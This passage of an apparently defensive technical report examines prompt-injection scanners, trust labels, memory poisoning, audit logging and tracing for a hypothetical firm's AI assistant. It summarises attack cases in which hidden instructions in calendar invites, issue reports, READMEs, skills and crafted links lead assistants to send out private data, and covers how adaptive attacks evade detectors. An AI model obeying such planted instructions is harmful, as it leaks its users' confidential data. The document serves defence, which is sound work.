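| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 47% | 81% | 0.1% |

None of the four scanners maintained the intended 1% false-positive rate on documents. On a million chunks a day, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 model would raise about 145,000 false alerts and catch three of ten harmless-sounding injections.

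In a separate experiment, Biswas placed harmless-sounding instructions in a fixed set of documents. The three released detectors gave them average scores of 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. He concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content and largely fail to detect that a document contains an order to the model. This is a serious weakness in an office, where a request to send a file or change a recipient can sound ordinary.

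Biswas emphasises that the detectors gave the attacks they missed, on average, at least a 99% probability of being safe. This finding is weaker than it appears, because he had to set the released detectors' thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028 to flag only 1% of harmless prompts. Any attack that scores below such a low threshold will necessarily look almost certainly safe. A company still can't find these attacks by sending borderline cases to a reviewer, because the detectors give them much the same scores as harmless text.

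The judge distinguishes hijacked documents from harmless ones better than its miss rate suggests. Given one of each at random, it scores the hijacked one higher about 91% of the time. Biswas attributes its misses to a poorly placed threshold, and a company could choose a better one by calibrating on its own documents. Recalibrating would do little for ProtectAI-v2, which ranked such pairs correctly only 42% of the time, worse than guessing.

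This test can establish only so much about scanning in general, because the judge is a small model and Biswas cut every input to 512 tokens, so the released detectors may never have received the instruction at the end of a longer document. But some of the missed attacks were effective. About two in five of the injections worked on two small open models without other protection, and the two larger detectors missed between 53% and 68% of those.

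### Instructions that belong in the document

Injected instructions are especially hard to find in software installation guides, which consist largely of commands. A genuine guide may tell its reader to run a script or copy a file to a server, so a hostile instruction looks much like the text around it. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, collected 500 README files, the introductory documents that accompany software projects, and added instructions that would make an AI agent send out a private file.

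Of twelve scanners tested from LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, eight detected no injections. Three others flagged at least 90% of the files with injections, but also 70 to 90% of the harmless ones. The toolkit's dedicated scanner for prompt injection flagged 30% of both groups, so a flagged file was no more likely to contain an injection than an unflagged one.

Six language models also judged whether each file was safe. Kao and colleagues' figures are more favourable than their description of the models as failing in most cases. GPT-4o and o3 each caught 90% of the instructions in the README itself, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 80%, all without flagging a harmless file. The other three caught 30% or less. When the instruction was in a linked document, no model caught more than 30%, perhaps because the models received only the README. An assistant that follows links would therefore have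 to scan each new page as it arrives.

All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests that Kao and colleagues used very few files for this test. If there were ten harmless files, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless file in five would still pass all ten about a tenth of the time. The judges also date from 2025 or earlier and received a one-sentence question, so current models with better guidance may be more accurate.

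Fifteen students each read three of the altered files, and none of them identified the added text as suspicious either. Kao and colleagues had asked them to improve the files' clarity and had not mentioned security, so the result doesn't show how a trained reviewer would do. But it suggests that Halvard can't count on employees to report a well-disguised instruction that the scanner missed.

Halvard has similar documents. A customer may write in a ticket, "Please send the repair record to my colleague", and a thief could write the same sentence. A scanner that reads only the ticket cannot tell the two requests apart. That requires checking permissions and customer records to establish who the colleague is and whether the customer may share the record.

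### Screening what the assistant remembers

Scanning may work better when the assistant saves a note to its memory, because there are far fewer notes than chunks and the scanner can run a narrower check. Users often want the assistant to remember instructions, such as a rule that every report should use metric units, and a scanner that looks for any instruction would flag them all. It is more useful to check whether the instruction seems to come from someone other than the user.

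*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests this second question. It studies instructions that one assistant stores in memory and copies into files, where other users' assistants pick them up. An off-the-shelf classifier flagged every infected note from the main attack, but it also wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless notes that read like instructions.

A false-positive rate of one in six would be unworkable for a million chunks, but it may be acceptable for memory, since the software can ask the user, who usually remembers whether she set the rule. The detection result is less certain than it looks, because all the infected notes came from one attack template and none were written to evade this classifier. The classifier also depends on some sign of who gave the instruction, which may be missing from the note if the assistant has already rewritten a supplier's demand as the user's preference.

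### Attackers who adapt to the scanner

All the results so far come from attacks that nobody had adjusted to the scanner in use. In the best-known study of attacks that were adjusted, Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve published defences with success rates above 90% (*The Attacker Moves Second*, October 2025, as summarised in Munirathinam's *Beyond Pattern Matching*, 2026). Scanner developers mainly respond by giving the scanner more context or by combining scanners that work in different ways.

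Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, present the best evidence for the first reply. Their scanner, CAD, assesses each sentence by its own meaning and by how much it changes the combined meaning of the user's request and the surrounding text, then deletes those it flags as malicious. They compared CAD with ten other defences on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks, with an assistant running on GPT-4o-mini. They used both a fixed attack and a program that rewrites the attack after each failure. The table gives some of the results.

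| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Success of the fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 62.6% | 56.1% | 49.7% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 47.4% | 7.9% | 16.0% |
| CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Progent | 62.0% | 7.9% | 7.8% |

Testing a scanner on a fixed attack is not enough. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks succeeded. Far fewer succeeded against CAD, which added almost no running time. Training CAD on reworded attacks improved it further, and some versions stopped every adaptive attack on AgentDojo, though the assistant completed somewhat fewer tasks.

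Progent, which restricts the assistant's tools and doesn't scan text, did about as well as CAD against adaptive attacks and completed more tasks when there was no attack. But on AgentDyn, a set of longer and more varied tasks, Progent completed only 6.7% of tasks, compared with 36.7% for CAD and 46.7% with no defence. Adaptive attacks on CAD succeeded in 8.6% of cases on AgentDyn.

A success rate of 8% is low for a single email, but if each attempt had an independent 8% chance, an attacker who made ten would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The adaptive program was also weaker than a real attacker could be. With no defence in place it did worse than the fixed attack, and a real attacker would use whichever worked better. CAD's result is therefore evidence of progress, but real attacks could succeed more than 8% of the time.

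Like the other detectors, CAD has difficulty with the office documents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't separate an instruction from useful information in the same sentence, so it has to keep or delete both. They did not report how many harmless sentences it deletes. The only sign of harm from these deletions is the fall in completed tasks, which was about one task in eight on AgentDojo and one in five on AgentDyn.

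### Stacks of different scanners

The argument for combining scanners is that an attacker has to get the same text past several different kinds of check. If three scanners each miss 30% of attacks and their misses are independent, all three will miss a given attack only 2.7% of the time.

Munirathinam tested this on his own open-source tool. One detector caught 20 of 20 attacks, but none after he adapted the attacks to it. All the detectors together caught all 20 adapted attacks, and 14 without a trained classifier. This shows that other detectors can catch attacks that one detector misses. But he adapted the attacks to only one detector, and an attacker facing all of them would adapt to all of them.

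The scanners' misses are probably not independent either. All four detectors in Biswas's test did worst on harmless-sounding instructions, even though one was a general-purpose language model and the others were trained classifiers. If three scanners miss the same 30% of attacks, using them together still misses 30%. Munirathinam found a similar weakness when he ran his tool's pattern rules on 8,276 attacks from three outside collections. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly tried to override the model's instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtle ones inside other text. Pattern rules should therefore catch most of the crude injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, but miss many of the more carefully written ones.

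False alarms also add up when any scanner in the stack can block a text on its own. Adding one of Munirathinam's detectors raised the false-positive rate on 339 harmless prompts from 0.9% to 3.8%. On 50 business documents he had not used to design the tool, the stack found 22 of 30 injections. Judging by his overall score, it apparently also flagged two of the 20 harmless documents. This sample is small, but a false-positive rate near 10% would make the stack useless for scanning a million chunks a day. Requiring two scanners to agree would reduce false alarms but would also miss any attack that only one of them detects.

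### A test that could settle the dispute

Supporters of scanning can cite CAD's results, but critics can reply that a more determined attacker would do better. Resolving this would require a test that measures both false alarms and the success rate of adaptive attacks at the same thresholds.

Measuring the false-positive rate requires a large sample of ordinary company text. If a scanner flags none of *n* harmless items, testers can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Even with no false alarms, Biswas's 778 harmless documents could only show that the rate is below about 0.4%. Showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless items with no false alarms, drawn from many different emails, tickets and files. Testers would have to set the thresholds before seeing any of these items.

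People who did not build the defence should write the attacks. They should know how every scanner in the stack works and where its thresholds are, and should attack the complete stack with both fixed and adaptive methods. They should count an attack as successful only if a current assistant carries out the attacker's goal, and should report the success rate after ten, a hundred and several thousand attempts. They should also run the same tasks on an assistant that has no scanner but limits what it can do after reading outside text.

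If few attacks succeeded after thousands of attempts, and the false-positive rate stayed near 0.01%, a company could reasonably let its assistant read widely with scanning as the main defence. If an attacker's chance of success kept rising with the number of attempts, scanning would still be worth using against crude injections, but the company would need to limit which sources the assistant reads or what actions it can take to stop a persistent attacker.

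## Can sources be divided into trusted and untrusted ones?

Halvard can keep outsiders' text away from its cost figures only if ordinary software can identify which text outsiders wrote. Information-flow control has the same requirement, because its checks are unreliable if the trust labels are wrong. The software has to rely on records of where the text is stored, who wrote it or what someone copied it from, because an attacker can choose the wording of the text itself. These records often conflict.

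### Location, author and content history

Suppose a supplier emails Halvard a data sheet for a new bearing. An engineer saves it in an internal folder that no outsider can open. A month later, she pastes two pages of it into her own test report.

| Where the text is now | Trust by location | Trust by author | Trust by content history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the supplier's email | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
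| Data sheet in the internal folder | Trusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Two pages in the engineer's report | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted |

The supplier's words are the same in all three rows, and an instruction injected into them would be as dangerous in the report as in the email. Even the second row depends on the software knowing who wrote the data sheet. A shared drive typically records who saved a file, in this case the engineer, and the PDF's author field contains whatever the supplier typed.

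The labels can also mark trustworthy text as untrusted. A rule based on the sender does this if the supplier emails back one of Halvard's own drawings unchanged. Location is the easiest of the three to check. Content history is the best guide to who wrote the text, but copying and pasting usually leaves no record.

Some systems deliberately copy outside text into an internal store. *Secure Multifaceted-RAG for Enterprise* (Byun, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for car engineers that asks an outside model for technical background and adds the reply to the company's own document pool. In the test, a filter judged 34 of 135 questions safe to send out, but 38 questions retrieved text from the outside model, so at least four questions judged too sensitive to send out received outside text from earlier requests. Byun and colleagues count this as a benefit, and it does help secrecy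 because reusing stored text sends nothing outside the company. But the internal pool now also contains outside text, which matters for integrity.

### Sources with several authors

A rule based on location would class an employee's calendar as trusted, although anyone who can send her an invitation can put text into it. In January 2026, The Hacker News reported that researchers at Miggo Security had used an invitation to get private meeting data out of Google's Gemini. The user only had to ask about her schedule for Gemini to write a summary of her meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could read under many companies' settings. The flaw was fixed after Miggo reported it. Each event lists its organiser, so Halvard could label events individually and treat those from outside organisers as untrusted.

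Software developers' issue trackers, like Halvard's support tickets, mix text from insiders and outsiders. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack through an issue tracker on GitHub, a site where developers share code. An outsider posted what looked like an ordinary fault report. When a user asked an AI agent to deal with it, the agent fetched information from private code repositories and published it in a public one. Excluding the report would have prevented the attack, but it would also have prevented the agent from doing the work the user had asked for.

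Ticketing software can record who wrote each entry, so it can label each one as trusted or untrusted. This fails when a support worker pastes a customer's email into an internal note, because the software records the worker as the author. The name on a web form is even less reliable, because the sender types it.

In a shared document, a single sentence may have two authors, and the "last modified by" field shows only one person. If one of twelve editors works for a supplier, labeling the whole document as trusted includes the supplier's sentences, and labeling it as untrusted includes everyone else's. A version history can show who typed what, but exporting the document as a PDF removes it.

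Summaries and memory hide the origin of text more thoroughly, because the assistant writes the text itself. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a harmless-looking document led Copilot to store a harmful instruction in its memory, which then influenced later conversations. They warn that such a note can return to the context as trusted guidance, and that information-flow control based on sources doesn't cover this case. That is true of systems that drop the source label when they store a note, but a system can avoid the problem by keeping the label on stored information, as SPA does.

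### Injections from trusted sources

Chang and colleagues call a source trusted if the system's policy designates it as trusted. An injection can therefore come from a source that is correctly labelled as trusted. In their example, an attacker who works for the company emails a colleague, and the assistant trusts the message because the policy designates internal senders as trusted.

An outsider who takes over an employee's account would also be trusted. A new message from that account is in the right place, has an employee's name on it and copies nothing from outside, so it meets all three criteria for trust. Better record-keeping wouldn't prevent this mistake.

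Chang and colleagues classify six publicly documented attacks, one of which came through a trusted source. That source was a "skill", a file of instructions that users install to teach an assistant a task. An attacker had hidden an extra instruction in a legitimate skill, where users who accepted the skill would not see it. Chang and colleagues chose the six cases for their variety, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

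Benchmarks are of little help here. AgentDojo doesn't specify whether the sources that contain its injections are trusted, so developers who test a label-based defence on it have to supply the labels themselves. FIDES's perfect score with suitable policies is therefore evidence that its checks work when the labels are right. The test doesn't measure whether a company can label its sources correctly.

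A company can limit the damage by giving each source authority over only certain matters. Chang and colleagues note that trusting a source doesn't authorise every instruction in it, and that the source's authority stays within the user's task and the policy. For example, Halvard's personnel department could tell the assistant how to answer questions about leave, but the assistant would still reject an instruction on one of the department's pages to email the payroll file.

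### What happens when labels are wrong

The October 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues makes two claims about imperfect labels and filters that the studies it cites do not support as worded. The first is that defences for one kind of retrieval remain vulnerable when 5 to 10% of the labels are corrupted. The second is that a confidentiality filter's recall, the share of sensitive questions it catches, fell to 74.35% when questions left out project names.

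The first claim comes from *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026), which studied assistants that combine ordinary search with a graph of the people, companies and systems mentioned in documents. Such an assistant can start from a permitted document and follow a shared name, such as a supplier that two departments use, to another department's confidential file. Without a check at that point, 95% of 350 ordinary questions led the assistant to retrieve something the user wasn't allowed to see. When the software checked the department and secrecy level of every item, none did. There were still none when Thornton randomly changed up to 5% of the secrecy labels, or in a separate test where an attacker forged department labels at rates of up to 10%.

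These results are narrow because both tests limited which labels could change. In the random test, Thornton left the department labels intact, so those labels still blocked other departments' files. In the forgery test, the attacker could relabel only documents the attacker had added. Oddly, no confidential file from the user's own department got through, even after a change had lowered its secrecy label. Thornton may have used the altered labels to decide what counted as a leak.

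Trust labels often have no second label to back them up. If Halvard's software marks a supplier's file as internal, the file's text is treated as trusted.

Liu and colleagues' own experiment gives better evidence that label errors matter. Their filter was meant to block the protected documents in a set of 192, but 12.5% of the labels were missing and it let unlabelled documents through. The model then copied protected text word for word in 9.4 to 12.5% of cases. Blocking unlabelled documents would have prevented this, but users would also have lost access to some documents they were entitled to see.

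The 74.35% figure comes from Byun and colleagues, whose filter checks engineers' questions, rather than documents, to decide which are too sensitive to send to an outside model. The filter caught 99.01% of the sensitive questions that named a project. The lower figure is for a mixed set of sensitive questions, 101 with project names and 90 without. The filter must therefore have caught about 42 of the 90, or 47%, so leaving out the names reduced detection far more than the survey suggests. A human expert caught only slightly more of the mixed set, 76.44%.

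Neither study tested trust labels, but the filter's poor result without project names suggests that guessing a label from a text's wording would be unreliable. The expert's result suggests that asking staff to guess wouldn't help much either. The pipeline should record the source of a text when it arrives, because that information may be gone later.

### False statements that contain no instruction

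A document can mislead the assistant without containing any instructions. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured this effect in August 2026 on Aegis, his own company's open-source software for storing AI agents' memories. He used LongMemEval, a public test in which an assistant answers questions about long chat histories.

For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary conversational language and reused the question's key words. These 360 false memories, which nobody refined afterwards, made up about 1.2% of the stored text. Karunanidhi labelled the false memories untrusted, as Aegis would label text from a web page, and the genuine conversations internal.

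The share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%. A false memory came first in the search results for every question, and false memories took up a fifth of the text the model received.

Aegis scans every memory before storing it, but its scanner accepted all 360 memories. It had caught 83.2% of indirect injections in a separate test, so it wasn't particularly weak. Karunanidhi argues that no scanner that looks only at the text can solve this problem, because a false statement may look exactly like a true one. To reject a wrong bearing price, a scanner would need the right price to compare it with.

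Aegis also uses trust labels to rank its search results. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score of a memory *m* for a question *q* is

score(*m*) = *w*ₛ · sim(*q*, *m*) + *w*ₜ · τ(*m*),

where sim measures how similar the memory is to the question, and τ is 0 for untrusted text and 0.7 for internal text. The two weights, *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ, set the importance of similarity and trust. A false memory outranks a genuine one if its advantage in similarity is greater than 0.7*w*ₜ/*w*ₛ.

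With Aegis's default weights of 0.60 for similarity and 0.15 for trust, this threshold is 0.175. The false memories had a similarity advantage of 0.32 because they echoed the questions, so the trust label made almost no difference and accuracy was 31.7%. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the threshold to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, still far below the original 85%.

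The new weights also kept useful text out of the search results. In another version of the test, Karunanidhi added no false memories but labelled the genuine answers untrusted. Accuracy fell from 85.83% to 4.17% because the search no longer retrieved any memory that contained an answer. The assistant nearly always replied that it didn't know, which is safer than giving a wrong answer.

Karunanidhi calls this version a constructed worst case, but it would be normal for Halvard's supplier comparison, since current offers can only come from suppliers.

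He concludes that no weight would work in a formula of this kind. He tried only two settings, with one search model, so the exact losses may not carry over to other systems. But any weight large enough to cancel an advantage of 0.32 also pushes down genuine outside text whose advantage is smaller.

His alternative, which he hasn't built, is to cap the amount of untrusted text in the context. Byun and colleagues already allow only one document from the outside model per question, though their aim is to keep answers grounded in the company's own facts. The right cap would be hard to choose. The false memories took up three of the fifteen places in the search results, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one would prevent Halvard's buyer from comparing offers.

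### What better labels would need

Labelling each passage would suit calendars, tickets and shared documents much better than labelling the whole source. Connectors would have to import the author of every comment and edit. The pipeline would then have to split the text wherever the author changes, or give a mixed chunk the label of its least trusted author. Thornton recommends that the system assign labels itself instead of accepting them from the person who uploads a file, and that it sign them cryptographically and audit them regularly.

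The label must also stay attached to the content until the assistant acts. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), a test of software for running AI agents, makes this point and adds that a connector that alters a result is part of the source, so Halvard would have to vet its connectors too. Suitable tools may be hard to find. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reported that practical ways to sign, version and audit documents in large indexes "remain scarce".

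Distrusting anything an outsider can edit is simpler, because the software only has to determine who could have written a text. It would have to check web forms, invitations and shared links as well as folder permissions, and it would need a record of past permissions, since a supplier who lost access in June may have edited the file in May. Only two of Halvard's six sources, internal email and the assistant's memory, would count as trusted, and both can contain text copied from outside.

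Developers should limit what untrusted text can make an assistant do, but they don't necessarily have to hide that text from the assistant. If they hid it, Halvard would lose the suppliers' offers, much as Aegis lost the genuine answers.

Copies and summaries can inherit the labels of their sources only if ordinary software tracks what went into them. SPA already does this inside an assistant, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a similar design for private data.

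Inheritance is harder across a whole company, because the software may not detect when the engineer pastes from a data sheet or retypes a table. Halvard could compare new internal documents with its stored outside text and label close matches, but this would probably miss paraphrases. Karunanidhi also cites a 2026 proof by Yedidel Louck that systems can be fooled if they infer trust from a text's content or its chain of copies. An attacker might pass text through the assistant's own summaries, or plant several sources that appear to confirm each other. Louck's remedy begins with permanently recording a text's origin when the system first stores it.

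If an "untrusted" label could be inherited but never removed, it would spread across the whole company as reports quoted suppliers and later reports quoted those reports, a problem known as label creep. To limit this, a named reviewer could restore trust in particular documents. Garby (2026) points out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that information-flow systems often relax their own guarantees to stay usable, and that a reviewer must scrutinise these exceptions.

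At Halvard, the reviewer would have to read the text that the extractor produces, not just the visible page. She would also have to check important facts against another source, because a document without injected instructions may still be false. The system should store her name with a hash of the approved text, so that any later change cancels the approval. Reviewing 300 outside documents a week at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, more than one full-time job. Halvard could review the documents that many answers rely on, such as data sheets for standard parts, but most price lists and emails would have to stay untrusted.

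## Can an injection that got through be traced and removed?

Most price lists and emails that Halvard's assistant reads will stay untrusted, and one of them may eventually carry an injection that no scanner flags. Halvard would then have to find out which text caused the harm and what else it influenced. The user may have little to report, as with EchoLeak, and files and web pages change, so an investigator can't reconstruct the context later from the documents alone. Ordinary software therefore has to record the evidence while the assistant works.

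### What to record

Suppose Halvard learns in June that a supplier has its cost figures. An investigator finds this invented record from May.

| Field | Sample entry | What the investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time and session | 12 May, 10:42, session 7710 | Which other steps belong to the same conversation |
| User and origin of the request | A buyer, typed in the chat window | Whether a person, a link or a schedule started the task |
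| Task | "Compare this year's bearing offers with our costs" | Whether the user asked for the action |
| Search query | Bearing price offers, current year | Why the search found the passage |
| Passage A | Price list, version 3, chunk 41, hash 9c2e | The exact text the model read |
| Source and author of A | Supplier upload folder, supplier's account, untrusted | What else the same author has uploaded |
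| Passage B | Cost file, version 12, chunk 3, hash 51bd, written by the finance department | Which secrets were in the context |
| Scanner result for A | Scanner version 5, score 0.03, passed | Which other documents passed the same version |
| Memory | No notes read, note 881 saved | Where the instruction may have survived |
| Tool call | Send email, outside address, text with four cost figures, sent | What left the company and where it went |

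The passage identifiers and the tool call's arguments matter most. The arguments show what the assistant sent and to whom, and the identifiers give the investigator a list of passages that may contain the injection. She also needs the version and hash, because the supplier may have replaced the price list with a clean one on 13 May. The scanner score is less useful here, since a missed injection will usually have a low score.

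Microsoft's audit log for Copilot records some of what an investigator would need to trace an injection. According to a February 2026 copy of Microsoft's documentation, the log includes the user, the time, the model version and every file or email that Copilot accessed. Each item can also have a flag for a detected injection, but an injection that Microsoft's software missed wouldn't be flagged. The common fields don't include the passage, the document's version, its author or a tool call's arguments. An investigator could therefore learn that Copilot read the forty-page price list, but not which page.

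The log also omits the text of prompts and responses. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft designed it this way for privacy and security. TechInformed reported that Microsoft's playbook for investigators directs them to separate tools when they need the text. Microsoft (2026) announced the playbook on 9 June. Investigators following it first establish who used the assistant and when, then what it accessed, and then consider the alerts. This order suits a missed injection, which may not have raised an alert.

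### What monitoring can look for

An investigation starts only if somebody notices a problem. An alert could flag a source that appears in the assistant's context for the first time, especially just before the assistant sends something out. Halvard hears from new customers every day, so an alert based on new sources alone would be useless. Either version would miss an attacker who has taken over an established supplier's account.

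Another alert flags passages that the search retrieves for unrelated questions. An attacker who wants to reach many employees might write text that matches questions about leave, bearings and travel. A harmless glossary could also trigger this alert, and it would probably miss the many attackers who target a single question. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies such targeted attacks.

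The argument for both alerts is based on how retrieval works and doesn't include error rates. Halvard should treat the alerts as advisory until it has measured how often they are right on its own logs.

Alerts on unusual volumes are also based on advice. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's playbook advises checking any user with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but warns that heavy users, automated workflows and testing can produce similar volumes. A thief needs only one email to steal the cost figures, so many thefts would fall far below this threshold.

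Researchers have tested alerts for tool calls that the user's request does not explain. *AttriGuard* (2026) checks whether the user's task would still justify the call if outside text could supply facts but not direct the assistant. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested AttriGuard on pairs of actions, such as a transfer to Alice, whom the user had named, and the same transfer to somebody else. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that may be due to chance. An earlier stage automatically passed 57.5% of the unauthorised actions, so they never reached AttriGuard's strict final check.

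In that test, Ahad and colleagues supplied the unauthorised actions themselves. AttriGuard did much better when they let the assistant work normally on 14 tasks with conflicting outside text. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 2.9% of runs with AttriGuard and 24.3% without it. This is good evidence that such a check can prevent harm, but an investigator shouldn't take its verdict as proof that an action was or wasn't authorised.

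### The Atlassian Rovo flaw

A check against the user's request fails if the attacker wrote the request. *RovoBlast* (2026), published by the security company Varonis on 7 August, describes such a flaw in Rovo, the AI assistant that Atlassian builds into Jira, Confluence and its other office software. The attack began when an employee clicked a crafted link, not when Rovo ingested a document. The link placed the attacker's text in Rovo's chat as though the employee had written it. Rovo could then gather company data and use its own research agent to send it to an outside website. Atlassian has since fixed the flaw, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* also reports.

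Because a single agent carried out the steps, they left an audit trail that Varonis says looked like "normal research". It appeared to show that an employee with ordinary access rights had asked for some research and the assistant had done it. A list of retrieved passages would not have revealed the cause, since the instruction wasn't in any of them. The origin of the request would have been more useful, but Rovo did not mark the session as having started from a link. A log of what the research agent sent to outside sites could also have exposed the theft.

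Varonis sensibly advises customers to review the assistant's logs and set alerts for unusual agent runs, but its own description of the attack suggests that a reviewer could easily miss it. An injection in a document might be just as hard to spot if it used the research agent during a genuine research task.

### Attributing an action to a passage

In the sample record, the investigator can start by searching the retrieved passages for the email address in the tool call. If the address is in the price list, she may need nothing more. Otherwise she has to work out which of perhaps twenty passages influenced the model.

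One method is to remove a passage and see whether the model would still take the action. *CausalArmor* (2026) calculates the influence of a part *X* of the context *C* on an action *Y* as

Δ(*X*) = log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*).

If the probability of the email is 60% with the price list and 2% without it, the price list scores 3.4. If removing another passage lowers the probability only to 55%, that passage scores 0.09. On AgentDojo, successful injections had a recognisable pattern, in which one outside passage gained influence while the user's request lost it.

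Other methods look for the exact words of the injection. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces an answer to a chunk and then to a span of characters inside it. In a case study in *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), an assistant had sent a user's private address data to an outsider. The paper's method identified first the email body responsible and then the injected sentence. This shows that such tracing is possible, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it succeeds.

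Removing one passage at a time to find the source of the harm can mislead. If two documents contain the same instruction, removing only one doesn't prevent the harm, so neither appears to be the cause. If two passages cause the harm only in combination, removing either one prevents it, so each appears to be the sole cause.

A high score also doesn't mean that a passage's influence was improper. Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases in which a user authorised an action that needed a particular value, such as Alice's account number for a transfer. The user supplied the value in one version, and the assistant looked it up with a legitimate tool in the other. The lookup made the same action seem more like an attack in all 24 cases. On average, adding the lookup changed the score more than replacing the action with an unauthorised one did. An investigator can use influence to find the passage, but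 she needs the user's request and company policy to judge whether the passage should have had that influence.

Rerunning a task gives more direct evidence than a score. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reruns a recorded task many times from a chosen step and compares how often the bad outcome occurs. Many runs are needed because models on shared servers can respond differently to the same input, even at their least random setting. Rerunning an early step also reruns everything after it, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the latest step where making the decision again still clearly changes it.

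Shah validated the method only on small artificial cases with a known cause. In one, the harm occurred only when two steps both went wrong, and the method gave those steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step almost nothing. The method also uses simulated tools. Halvard would need them too, because a rerun with real tools could send the cost figures again.

### NeuroTaint

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, automate much of this search. Their program, NeuroTaint, published in April 2026, analyses the logs of finished tasks, so it explains actions but doesn't block them. It builds a graph that connects outside text to later tool calls and memory notes. For each sensitive tool call, NeuroTaint looks for traces of the outside text in four ways:

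1. It searches for a unique code that it added to the text on arrival.
2. It searches for copied fragments.
3. It compares meanings, to find paraphrases.
4. It splits long documents into pieces and compares each piece separately.

An injection can also change which tool the assistant uses without leaving any of its words in the call. If the four searches find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the outside text with a neutral placeholder and has a language model predict whether the assistant would still have made the call. NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the assistant to check, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate.

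Like SPA, NeuroTaint stores the source labels with each memory note, so it can trace an injection that takes effect days later.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own, half of which contained a real flow from outside text to a sensitive tool. They compared it with FIDES, Microsoft's information-flow system.

| Evidence of the flow | Cases | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES |
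|---|---|---|---|
| Added code | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Copied fragments | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Similar meaning in one part of a long text | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Effect on the decision only | 40 | 37 | 17 |

NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real flows and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 200 scenarios. FIDES found 108 and wrongly flagged 106. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which is designed to block risky paths, not explain them. FIDES also flagged nothing on four of the twenty agent frameworks, possibly because of how it was connected to them. Those four frameworks account for 40 of its 92 misses.

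The main results come from GPT-4.1 mini, a model weak enough that it carried out most of the attacks. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the assistant, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the labelled flows, partly because the stronger model carried out fewer attacks. The test is also very new, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, lists NeuroTaint as not yet peer-reviewed. The survey reports that no benchmark in its catalogue tests the complete chain of records from source to outcome.

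A flow can be harmless, since a price in the buyer's report should come from a supplier's offer. Cai and colleagues therefore had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, review the 203 flows that NeuroTaint flagged. It dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows. Halvard could use NeuroTaint this way to shorten an investigator's list, with a person making the final decision.

### Removing the injection

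Once the investigator has identified the price list, Halvard should remove it and its traces in this order:

1. Isolate the source by suspending the supplier's upload folder and blocking its emails. Save a copy of the file as evidence, where the assistant can't read it.
2. Delete the document from the drive, and its chunks and embeddings from every index. If the original stays on the drive, the next sync may restore the deleted chunks.
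3. Clear the cached answers, summaries and memory notes that the assistant derived from the document.
4. Search the log for other sessions that read the passage or anything derived from it.
5. Rescan the remaining documents with an updated scanner, and repeat the buyer's request with simulated tools to see whether the assistant still tries to send the email.

Halvard will probably have to repeat steps 3 and 4 until it finds no new sessions or documents. Suppose fourteen sessions read the price list and one of them wrote a report to the shared drive. Nine more sessions may have read that report, and some of those may have saved notes. If memory notes keep their source labels, Halvard can delete just the affected ones. Otherwise it has to delete or review every note that those sessions saved after reading the passage, including the users' genuine preferences.

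The attacker may also have planted several copies. Zhang and colleagues' system, RAGForensics, starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the passages that best match the question, has a language model judge whether each one caused the answer, and removes those that did. It then searches again, because removing some passages lets others into the results. It stops when it has found enough harmless passages to fill the list of results.

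This is a good way to find copies that a search for one hash would miss. But it depends on a user noticing the wrong answer, and it cleans only the document store, so caches and memory have to be cleaned separately. Deletion also can't recall an email that has been sent. Halvard would still have to deal with the supplier that has its cost figures and replace any passwords the assistant exposed.

### Keeping the logs private

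A log with everything an investigator might want would itself be a valuable target, because it would hold questions about salaries, passages from confidential files and the full text of emails. A technician with access to the log could read documents that permission filtering otherwise hides from him.

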